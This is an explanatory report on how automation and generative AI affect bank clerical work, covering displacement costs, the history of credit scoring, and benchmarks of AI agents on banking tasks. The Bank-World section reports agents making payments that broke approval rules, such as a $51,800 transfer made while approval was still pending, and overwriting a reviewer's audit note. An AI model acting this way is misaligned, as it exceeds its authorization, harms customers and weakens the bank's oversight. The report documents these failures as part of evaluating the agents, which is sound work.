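Data on displaced workers of all kinds give a rough idea of what losing a long-held job costs. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) reports that people who lost such jobs between 2008 and 2010 earned about half as much in the first months and were still earning 15 percent less after five years. For a median teller, 15 percent is about $6,500 a year. The underlying research, *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018), covers Washington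 State during a severe recession, so losses in normal times may be smaller. Most of the loss in that study came from lower hourly pay rather than shorter hours.

The change in a displaced teller's pay would depend heavily on the next job. Among the occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists as similar, median pay is 4 percent higher than tellers' for customer service representatives, 12 percent lower for receptionists and 24 percent lower for cashiers.

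### Which clerical workers would find it hardest to move now?

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, an analysis published by Brookings, tried to identify the people for whom losing a job to AI would be most costly. They combined AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, with four characteristics of the people in it:

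- **Savings.** People with money in the bank can take longer to look for a suitable job.
- **Age.** After the 2008 recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.
- **Location.** Places with more jobs nearby offer more alternatives.
- **Transferable skills.** The researchers compared the skills in each occupation with those in every other, giving more weight to large and growing occupations.

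*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks 356 occupations from 0 to 100 percent by workers' capacity to adapt, giving each part of the measure equal weight. An occupation at 25 percent has a higher capacity to adapt than a quarter of the workforce. Professional and managerial workers average 73 percent, while administrative support workers average 36 percent and have the highest AI exposure of any major group.

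Most people in jobs highly exposed to AI are in a fairly good position to change jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million have above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million are also in the quarter with the lowest capacity, and 86 percent of these are women. More than two-thirds of the 6.1 million are general office clerks (2.5 million) or secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million). General office clerks score 22 percent on capacity to adapt, payroll clerks 15 percent, and secretaries and administrative assistants 14 percent.

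The ten occupations that make up the 6.1 million do not include tellers, bookkeepers, or insurance claims clerks (whose exposure score is 30 percent). Tellers still aren't necessarily safe, because the group includes only people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, and a phone app can eliminate a teller's work without generative AI. The exposure scores also describe what GPT-4-generation models could do, and current models can do considerably more.

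The 6.1 million figure is uncertain. General office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents make up 3.8 million of the total and score between 22 and 24 percent, just under the cutoff of 25, so a small change in the method could move all of them out of the group. Manning and Aguirre give a total of 3.3 million in the summary of the book-chapter version. The broader finding that clerical workers have high exposure and few resources is more reliable because it held up when the researchers calculated the index in other ways.

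Some of the evidence behind the index is also mixed. Savings clearly help people get through unemployment, but most studies find that they do little to raise pay in the next job. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost about 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school. Clerks may lose a smaller share of their pay than the professionals who score higher on the index, but they have much less money to cover the loss.

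The ranking is probably most useful when only a few people lose their jobs at a time. The studies behind it mostly follow workers laid off from one employer while similar jobs were still available elsewhere. A teller's skills transfer most easily to customer service, reception and other office work. If banks, insurers and hospitals all cut clerical staff in the same few years, displaced clerks would be competing for these jobs while employers were eliminating them.

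## What happened when banks automated lending decisions?

Machines mostly took over routine work from bookkeepers, check clerks and tellers, and the need for judgment seemed to protect the rest of their jobs. Lending is the main exception. Underwriting, or deciding whether a borrower is likely to repay, used to depend on experience and discretion, but in the 1990s computers took over much of it, and in the best tests they did it better than people. Lenders still employ hundreds of thousands of people to make loans because the decision is only one part of the work.

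### Why copying the underwriters failed

Before 1990, mortgage underwriters used cutoffs that limited the size of the loan relative to the value of the house and the share of the borrower's monthly income that could go to debt payments. Applying a cutoff was routine, but underwriters had to use judgment when an applicant missed one cutoff and looked strong in other ways. According to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen's *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, the developers of one early computer system described this process as "intuitive rather than scientific".

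In the early 1990s, several lenders tried to turn that intuition into software. The mortgage lender Countrywide built its system by watching expert underwriters make decisions. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that Countrywide mainly wanted to handle more loans per employee, after a surge in refinancing had left it short of qualified underwriters. By 1995, people in the industry seriously doubted the accuracy of such systems, because the designers had copied underwriters' decisions without checking whether those decisions were right.

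Few mortgages default, so a single underwriter saw too few defaults to learn, for example, how far a strong credit record makes up for a small down payment.

### How a scorecard works

To build a credit score, a lender examines thousands of past loans to see which borrowers defaulted, then estimates how much each fact in an application raises or lowers the risk. The lender assigns points to each fact, and the total replaces the loan officer's overall impression. Lenders have used some kind of score since at least the 1970s. The modern FICO score, introduced in 1989, sums up a person's borrowing record in one number, and a higher number means a lower risk.

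Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, so their standards shape what lenders offer. In the 1990s Freddie Mac produced a one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet, for a program aimed at lower-income borrowers. Here points measure risk, and a loan with more than 15 fails. Foote and colleagues worked through three hypothetical loans:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
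|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the house's value | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| FICO score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| Total risk points | 14 | 17 | 15 |
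| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Loan A's payments take more than half the borrower's income, when the normal limit was 36 percent, but an excellent credit record makes up for it. Loan B is well within the income limit but fails because of the borrower's credit record. An underwriter might have made the same kind of trade-off, but the scorecard makes it the same way every time. A FICO score over 790 is worth 33 points more than a score of 640.

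On many scorecards, the odds of default double over a fixed number of points. If that number were 10 here (an invented figure), the 3-point gap between the loans would make loan B's odds of default about 23 percent higher than loan A's, since 2 to the power 0.3 is about 1.23.

### The scorecard against the underwriters

Freddie Mac tested the worksheet on about 1,000 mortgages it had bought from one lender. Scoring a sample of 700 took a few hours. Human underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. Under each method, about half of the loans were rated good enough to buy, but often not the same ones.

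Over the next three years, loans that had failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that had passed. They were also nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind. Loans the underwriters had rejected did about as well as those they had approved.

Freddie Mac later ran the same loans through the 1995 version of its underwriting software, and the software's decisions differed from the underwriters' on 48 percent of them. Random decisions with the same approval rates would have differed on about 50 percent.

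Lenders normally never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In this test, the outcomes were known because the lender had already made every loan. But Freddie Mac ran the test while it was developing software for lenders to use. Its investigators had also flagged the loans beforehand as outside its guidelines, so the underwriters had harder cases than usual and might have done better on an ordinary mix.

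### How scoring spread

In 1995, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae encouraged lenders to use credit scores and released underwriting software called Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter. A lender typed in the details of a loan and got an answer. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", a person had to underwrite the loan.

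Lenders were slow to adopt the systems. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, staff needed training, and neither company accepted the other's decisions. In the first half of 1997, lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. Use rose sharply during the refinancing boom of 1998, when lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters, and reached just over 60 percent in 2001. In 2023, lenders used the two systems for about two-thirds of US mortgages.

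Scoring spread through credit cards and other consumer loans in the same period. By the late 1990s or soon after, mortgage lenders were using scores throughout the life of a loan, not just to approve it, according to a manager at the scoring company in American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring*. Banks also began scoring small businesses, typically by combining the owner's personal credit record with facts about the firm.

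### More loans, or fewer defaults?

Better predictions let a lender reject more bad borrowers, approve more good ones, or lend more to the same people. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) reports that credit scoring raised profits by about $1,000 a loan at one large auto finance company. About half the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safer ones.

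Mortgage lenders mainly lent more. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of the two systems. Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while Desktop Underwriter at first only automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines. Lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the choice had little to do with how they planned to lend. Among Loan Prospector users, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 22 percent. House prices rose faster where these lenders had a larger share of the market.

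Speed mattered less than looser borrowing limits. Adopting either system cut the average time from application to closing by about four days. Foote and colleagues found that refinancing took about 10 business days less than before 1995, but their figure does not separate the effect of underwriting software from that of other improving technology. Several lenders reported that the software saved them no money at first. In the first section's formula, the labor saving per loan was small, and most of the growth in lending came from the looser limits instead of lower costs.

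Banks that used credit scoring for small businesses also made more loans of under $100,000, at higher average prices and with higher average risk, according to *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (Berger, Frame and Miller, 2005). An earlier version of the study suggests that these banks were reaching borrowers who would otherwise have got no credit. A bank that uses scoring can therefore end up with riskier loans, even if the scores are accurate, because it chooses to approve more applicants.

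### Who decides better?

The strongest evidence comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied one of the ten largest US auto lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to about 140,000 loans.

The automated loans earned 10 percent more profit and defaulted 7 percent less often. They also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more.

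Incentives explain part of the difference. Underwriters bid against other lenders for each loan, and a low interest rate helped them win. The lender had stricter rules for risky borrowers who wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters approved many risky loans just below that threshold, at lower interest rates than the machine set. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the threshold was 8 percentage points lower for the machine than for the underwriters. The lender might have narrowed this gap by rewarding underwriters differently, as the Latin American bank in an earlier section redirected its staff by changing their targets.

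The rest of the difference seems to come from the limits of human analysis. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on loans whose outcome was hard to predict, which are the cases that automation is usually expected to leave to people. Some loans are hard to predict because many facts in the file interact, which computers handle well, and others because the file is missing something important.

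### Do people improve on the machine's decision?

Most lenders let staff override the software. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the value of this with 428 firms. The firms were suppliers that let business customers pay later, not banks. All used a credit-rating service that recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a slider for adjusting the recommendation.

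Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 percent more among suppliers with the slider. But the benefit came almost entirely from customers that were private firms with no social media accounts, which the model had little data on. For other customers, the model did just as well alone. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had more late payments, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales. Their total orders rose much more than other suppliers' orders.

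A small-business lender in China relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then hired new officers to make the final decisions. It brought people back because the AI was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow. The AI rejected so many because a cap on interest rates kept the lender from charging risky borrowers more. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

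On average, the officers' changes to the AI's terms reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, although slightly more than half of their decisions raised it. Officers did better when they used information that the AI lacked, such as the story behind a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday. Tiredness before dinner had a smaller effect.

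These figures have two problems. For loans the AI would have refused, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. They also looked only at approved loans, so they could not count any benefit from officers rejecting bad borrowers whom the AI had approved.

The way lenders ask loan officers to work with a model may also affect lending decisions. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

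These studies support having people decide some loans, but only weakly support letting them override the model on every loan. Yet Khoei notes that some lenders still leave most decisions to people. That may be sensible, because a model learns from past loans and can make mistakes when conditions change suddenly.

### What happened to jobs and pay

Lenders still need people to find borrowers, explain their options, collect documents and deal with unusual cases. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers*, software may do all the underwriting for a simple consumer loan while a loan officer still guides the applicant. Many officers also look for new business, and some earn a commission on each loan.

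Loan clerks are easier to follow over time. The table uses the employer survey's counts for May of 2003, 2007, 2011 and 2025.

| Year | Loan interviewers and clerks | Compared with 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 179,080 | −25% |
| 2007 | 239,810 | – |
| 2011 | 186,240 | −22% |
| 2025 | 164,790 | −31% |

Most mortgage lenders already used the software by 2003, yet the number of clerks rose by a third over the next four years, then fell with the housing market. Over this period the number of clerks seems to have depended more on how many people were borrowing than on whether software or people made the lending decisions. The figures start too late to show whether clerks lost jobs when lenders first adopted the software. A separate count of full-time clerks from FRED goes back to 2000, but it jumps from 121,000 in 2002 to 179,000 in 2003, probably because of a change in the survey as well as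 a refinancing boom.

Clerks' pay rose only slightly faster than inflation. Their average pay rose 47 percent, from $35,810 in 2011 to $52,520 in 2025, according to Wagedex's *Loan Interviewers and Clerks Salary*, which republishes the Bureau's data for 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 42 percent over the same period.

The effect on underwriters is harder to see, because the Bureau counts them as loan officers. If software had eliminated thousands of underwriting jobs while lenders hired the same number of salespeople, the total would not have changed. Frey and Osborne rated loan officers as fully automatable in 2013. Loan officers held 283,000 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau expects that number to grow by 1 percent by 2035. Their median pay was 1.5 times the typical worker's.

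That is higher than one might expect from Autor and Thompson's theory, in which pay falls when a machine takes over an occupation's expert task. But selling takes skill too, and there is no way to know what loan officers would have earned without the software.

### The duty to explain a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

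A scorecard makes this easy to automate. Software can compare the applicant's points with those of a typical successful applicant and list the facts that lowered the score most. Loan B failed entirely because of the borrower's credit record, so the lender would look there for specific reasons, such as missed payments or high card balances.

The duty is harder to meet with a complex model. The Chinese lender's AI uses more than 20,000 variables. Many overlap, so removing any one might not change the decision, and different methods of ranking them can produce different lists of "main" reasons. A US lender could still use such a model, but it would have to show that the reasons it gave were the real ones. This makes simpler models more attractive, even when they predict slightly less accurately.

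Lenders must give reasons for refusing a loan but not for approving one, so they can automate approvals more easily than refusals. Sending doubtful applications to a loan officer doesn't remove this duty. An officer who rejects someone on a hunch must still give specific reasons, and one who relies on a score must be able to explain which factors produced it.

### How far does the precedent carry over?

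Lending was unusually well suited to scoring because a borrower eventually either repays or doesn't, and lenders had records of that outcome for thousands of past loans, along with the same few facts about each borrower. Much of the other judgment in a bank doesn't produce such clear records. When a clerk settles a disputed charge, for example, there may be no record years later of whether the decision was right, so a scoring model has nothing to learn from. The success of credit scores is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine could have done that clerk's job.

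Lending shows that experience is poor evidence of good judgment when people rarely learn how their decisions turned out. Freddie Mac's underwriters had been trained for the work, yet the loans they approved did no better than the ones they rejected. Other bank staff who seldom see the results of their decisions may have the same problem, and a bank would need a similar test to find out.

The effect on jobs is the least safe part of this history to apply to AI. Lenders still needed loan clerks after adopting credit-scoring software because it could not collect pay stubs, chase missing signatures or explain closing papers to nervous buyers. If AI can do those tasks too, more borrowing will not necessarily mean more work for clerks.

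## What can generative AI do that earlier bank machines could not?

Check imaging, like lending software, left some work to people. Autor and colleagues found that clerks at Cabot Bank still had to read bad handwriting, find out why a deposit didn't balance and settle overdrafts, because nobody could write these tasks as if-then instructions. More generally, computers could not mediate disputes with customers or handle cases that no programmer had foreseen.

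As of late 2026, AI can do part of each of these tasks, sometimes as well as a person. But the quality of its work varies widely, and in most tests it still fails too often for a bank to leave it unsupervised.

### How learning from examples replaces written rules

A clerk who keys in check amounts recognizes a sloppy 7 at once but could not list everything that makes it a 7. A learning system does not need such a list. It starts as a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an image into a guess. During training, a procedure compares each guess with the right answer and shifts the numbers slightly to improve the guess. After enough examples, the numbers contain a rule that nobody wrote, and the system also guesses well on new images.

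Credit-scoring systems also learn from examples, but only from past loans with known outcomes. A language model, the kind of system behind generative AI, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, which includes bookkeeping lessons, fee schedules and letters of complaint. It can therefore try to handle an overdraft dispute even if the bank has no record of how past disputes turned out.

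This approach has two drawbacks. An auditor can read an if-then rule but can only test a learned one. Also, an ordinary program stops when a case fits none of its rules, so the case goes to a person, but a language model will usually produce an answer anyway.

### Bad handwriting

At Cabot, people keyed the amounts that the software could not read. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on harder material, 500 handwritten documents including letters, medical records and business papers. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85 out of 100, and people scored 77.09. People scored 14 points higher on tables, but the model scored higher on ordinary text. The researchers suspect the model's lead on text was partly because it followed the required format more closely.

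These scores probably understate how well AI could read a check today. Two-thirds of the documents were in Chinese, and most checks are easier to read because the writer gives the amount in both figures and words. Google has also released stronger models since. In *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (2025), staff at U.S. Bank used AI to find the signature, payee and amounts on 110 checks in many layouts without first training it on checks. Other tests are less informative. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models named the bank on computer-generated checks almost perfectly but had only three banks to choose from.

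Zhang and colleagues also measured how often errors came from guessing. For each passage a model got wrong, they used a separate language model to judge whether the wrong version or the correct one was more probable as text. If the wrong one was, they concluded that the model had filled in likely text instead of reading what was on the page. Between 63 and 91 percent of the models' errors were of this kind, compared with 49 percent of people's. People more often left an unreadable passage incomplete.

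For a bank, the type of error matters more than the small gap in accuracy. It takes a keyer a few seconds to enter an amount that the software rejects, but a plausible wrong amount goes into somebody's account and may stay there until the customer notices.

### Deposits that don't balance

Adding up a deposit was always routine, but finding out why the total was wrong was hard. The closest recent tests of AI on this work use company accounts, which are more complicated than a shop's deposit. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in fictional companies at month-end. In 61 of these tasks, the model had to match two sets of records and explain or correct the differences.

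In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best on these reconciliation tasks, meeting 59.4 percent of the experts' grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the full set of 160 tasks completely right in all eight attempts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts the top score across all task types at 56.4 percent in July and 71.5 percent now, but the newer figure comes from a reduced set of 100 tasks. Mercor still concludes in *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that AI cannot reliably close a firm's books. The company sells training data written by experts, so it benefits when tests show that models have more to learn.

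Ordinary software can fix some of these failures. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for accounting entries and a balance sheet. No model got more than 46 percent of the balance sheets exactly right. DeepSeek Chat got only 6.7 percent right, but when the researchers ran its entries through a conventional ledger program, 47.3 percent came out right. The model had often read the documents correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic, which bank computers have done since the 1950s.

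When the researchers showed the models where their totals disagreed with the ledger, correct balance sheets became 30 to 33 percentage points more common, but smaller models got worse at detecting contradictions between documents. For a clerk whose job is to find discrepancies, that loss outweighs the gain. The six models tested are weaker than the best ones now available.

Most of the mistakes that stronger models still make are errors of judgment. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), the best of three attempts had the right amount 97.8 percent of the time, but models often chose the wrong account or left out a line. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested AI on building financial spreadsheets, 85 percent of the strongest systems' failed attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment, and 13 percent from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet.

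### Overdrafts, disputes and unforeseen cases

An agent is an AI system that acts through software, for example by changing an account instead of just describing the change. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent answers simulated bank customers. The agent must find the relevant rules among about 700 linked policy documents and update the account correctly. Its score depends only on whether the account ends up in the correct state.

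*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published results were around 25 percent, and only about 40 percent when researchers put the relevant documents directly into the model's instructions. The best model on Mercor's leaderboard now scores 59.8 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. If the 25 and 59.8 percent figures come from the same version of the test, the success rate has more than doubled within a year.

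*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each. In half of the tasks, the agent worked from a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated colleague supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions, so these tasks more closely resemble cases that nobody planned for.

| Model | Single assignments fully right | Tasks with a colleague fully right | Single assignments right on all eight tries (of 25) | Payments that broke the approval rules |
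|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 42.5% | 8 | 13 of 63 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 44.0% | 6 | 11 of 61 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 0 | 17 of 64 |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 1 | 0 of 67 |

The last column counts the attempts in which the agent made a payment, across nine tasks that Rupawalla audited. In one attempt, Gemini read that a revised approval was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, when the bank had authorized only $43,650, while in another attempt at the same task it waited.

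In one Bank-World task, agents made an error like the mistaken double fees at Cabot. They had to credit a customer for returned goods and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again, which usually left the customer $344.20 short. Cabot fixed its problem by giving one person the whole account. The agents already handled the whole account, but they still didn't check how their two steps fit together.

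Agents also left work unfinished. On single assignments, they reached the right decision in 574 of 800 attempts but failed to carry out the required actions in 173 of those, or 30 percent. A bank that used them would still need someone to check for missed actions.

These tasks mostly involve commercial loans and payments, and they are harder than much of what an exceptions clerk handles. Clerks make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need their error rate on the same cases. But no bank would accept a 20 percent rate of unauthorized or incorrect payments, however difficult the cases.

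### Upset customers

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI voice systems on a fictional bank's credit card line, using simulated callers who wanted to freeze, replace or activate a card. Across 3,300 calls, individual systems handled between 43 and 71 percent correctly. Almost all the calls connected, so most failures happened in the conversation or in what the system did to the account.

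*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) then tested harder calls to a utility's billing line, with two to four requests each, angry callers and background noise. Fourteen systems completed between 17.3 and 44.7 percent of calls. A television in the background cut the average completion rate from 38.7 to 8.6 percent, because systems treated the broadcast as the caller's voice. Completion rates were similar for angry and calm callers, but the two groups made different requests, and the callers were simulated, so their anger was only a style of speaking.

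More worryingly, the callers often could not tell when a call had gone wrong. They considered their problem solved in 2,072 calls, but the system had made an error in 54.2 percent of those, such as saying it had recorded a payment when it had not. A bank that judged its phone system by customer satisfaction would miss these errors.

Firms may accept a lot of failures partly because the price is low. The best system cost about 21 cents a call, excluding phone charges and hosting. A customer service representative at a lender earns that much in about 33 seconds at median pay.

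In August 2024, the online retailer Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats with real customers. It randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled standard requests while they dealt with everything else. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the agent handled chats faster and that customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but they rated the agent's chats much lower.

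Workers could take over when the AI agent ran into difficulty. This preserved quality when the agent simply could not solve the problem, but it worked less well when the software alerted workers because the customer was already frustrated. In those cases, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. They did better when they stepped in early on their own initiative.

The agent was an early one, and fewer than 10 percent of chats were simple enough for it. But the result casts doubt on a common plan for call centers, to have AI take every call first and people handle the ones that go badly, because the customer may be harder to help by the time a person takes over.

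### What happens when clerks work with AI?

Many studies of AI and office productivity look at systems that help a person do the work. The best known, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed customer-support agents who received suggested replies from a chatbot while talking to customers. The agents' productivity, measured by issues resolved, rose 15 percent on average and up to 30 percent for less experienced agents, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The suggestions helped novices work more like the best agents.

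If each agent resolves 15 percent more issues an hour, a call center needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work to handle the same number of issues. That is a smaller saving than Cabot got from either of its reorganizations, and well below the annual turnover rate of most call centers.

A second experiment in the review had nearly the opposite effect on novices. Researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, some of whom had a chatbot that made the first contact and screened out people who weren't interested. Less skilled agents became slower because the remaining customers were harder to deal with, and these agents reported stress and lower morale. More skilled agents reported more motivation and satisfaction.

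The benefit to novices depends on how the firm uses the AI. New staff learn faster if it suggests answers to them, but if it takes the easy cases, they lose the work they used to learn on. Alibaba's workers were in a situation similar to the second, yet they gave more attention to their remaining chats and switched away from them less often.

The evidence for accounting relies more on opinions. Benchek and colleagues cite a Stanford survey of 277 accountants by Choi and Xie, which found that AI improved the quality of their work. The accountants also worried about data security and their jobs. The survey shows that accountants find the tools useful, but it is weak evidence of how many hours a bookkeeping department would save.

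### What exposure scores measure

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs often rely on exposure scores. Researchers judge whether AI could do or speed up each task in an occupation, then average the results. In a widely used version by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, could substantially cut the time it takes without lowering quality. A clerk with ten exposed tasks out of twenty would score about 0.5.

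Researchers at the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, also look at how exposure to AI varies across an occupation's tasks. They classify a job as open to automation if AI can do nearly all of its tasks. If AI can do some tasks well and others hardly at all, they expect it to help workers more than replace them.

Scores from different studies can't be compared directly. Manning and Aguirre's 30 percent for insurance claims clerks includes work that AI would only speed up. The 0.51 for accounting, from a Harvard Business School analysis that Benchek and colleagues cite, measures how readily AI could substitute for people. Accounting's higher score therefore doesn't show that its jobs are in more danger.

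A fixed score also goes out of date. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the AI exposure of 9.4 million individual U.S. job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 instead of giving each occupation one number. Finance and insurance was among the most exposed sectors. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From late 2023, about 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and about 39 percent from changes in the tasks they listed for similar jobs. A single score per occupation would have missed the changes in tasks. Other things also affected hiring in those years, so the study does not establish that AI caused the decline.

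Exposure scores cannot show whether a bank will actually use the technology, whether cheaper service will bring in more customers, or what managers will do with the time saved. In banking's past, those three things strongly affected how many clerks kept their jobs. An average score also treats all tasks alike, although a job may depend on the one task that AI cannot do.

### Do people keep the last task?

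The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that when machines do some of the tasks in a job, the tasks left to people become more valuable. Their "O-ring" model is named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the quality of the product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task badly spoils the whole product. Automating some tasks frees the worker to concentrate on the rest.

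Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a perfectly settled dispute is worth $20 to a bank and that a clerk spends 20 minutes on each one. She spends half the time checking the records and half talking to the customer, and does each task at 80 percent of perfect quality. The overall quality is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so the settlement is worth $12.80. If a machine checks the records at 90 percent quality, the clerk can spend all 20 minutes with the customer and reach 95 percent. The overall quality rises to 85.5 percent, and the settlement is worth $17.10. Each percentage point of quality in the conversation used to be worth 16 cents and is now worth 18. The conversation has become the bottleneck, so a clerk who is good at it is worth more to the bank.

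This is close to Bessen's account of tellers, whom banks came to value for dealing with customers once ATMs handed out the cash. It also explains why averages of exposed tasks can overstate job losses. But the model depends on people still having some tasks to do, and if the machine can also talk to customers, no bottleneck remains to protect the clerk's job.

The machine doesn't have to match the clerk's quality to replace her. In the example, the bank keeps $9.10 per dispute after paying her. A machine that does both tasks at almost no cost would bring in more than that once its conversations reached about 51 percent quality, compared with her 95 percent. The bank would then have reason to replace the whole job at once, after a period when her work had been gaining value.

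If the dispute were worth $200 instead of $20, the machine's conversations would have to reach about 91 percent before the bank did better without her. On this reasoning, AI would take over small disputes first, and people would keep handling large ones until AI was nearly as good as they are.

The tests support both sides. People are currently needed to check AI's work, since it often makes the right decision and then fails to carry it out properly. But that work is secure only while machines remain bad at it. Check sorters could not settle overdrafts, so for decades clerks who lost sorting work could move to handling exceptions. Language models are improving at reading, bookkeeping and customer service at the same time, so a clerk who moves from one of these tasks to another may find AI improving at the new one too.

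### Liability, fraud, audit and customers

Clerks keep their jobs partly for reasons that have little to do with ability. Banks already use agents, but within limits. BNY, a large U.S. bank, has more than 125 AI uses in operation, and agents at the Singapore bank DBS draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). In an example from PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), a fund manager in Hong Kong emails BNY about an unsettled transfer when it is the middle of the night in New York, and an agent can read the message and pull the records.

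The time clerks spend checking an agent's work limits how much labor the agent saves. Suppose a case takes a clerk 10 minutes to do and 4 minutes to check. If the agent gets 55 percent of cases fully right, as the best model did on Bank-World's single assignments, the clerk spends 4 minutes checking each case and another 10 minutes redoing each of the 45 percent that are wrong. The average is 8.5 minutes per case, a saving of 15 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, the average falls to 5 minutes, a saving of 50 percent. Better accuracy could therefore sharply reduce the need for clerks even if they still checked every case.

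Audit requirements make it harder for banks to stop having people review AI agents' work, because a bank has to be able to show later who decided what, and on what evidence. In one Bank-World task, agents had to update a loan file that already contained a reviewer's note. In 31 of 32 attempts, they replaced the note and lost its record that the supporting documents were already attached. *Crypto Accounting Bench* recommends that firms keep human review, and a way to undo entries, even for models that pass its tests.

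Fraud is a problem whether the software acts for the bank or for the customer. In Meyer and colleagues' test of a bank card line, the voice systems were good at refusing callers who failed the identity check, but they would still tell such a caller which detail was wrong, which helps a thief who calls back. Customers are also beginning to use software that deals with the bank for them. Two industry leaders said at a June conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026). By October, four of the largest U.S. banks let customers' AI agents see accounts but not move money on their own (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

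The law on who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake is still unsettled. In December, regulators were reportedly examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, including whether they were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Banks will have a stronger reason to keep people approving payments if they have to bear the losses than if they can pass them to customers.

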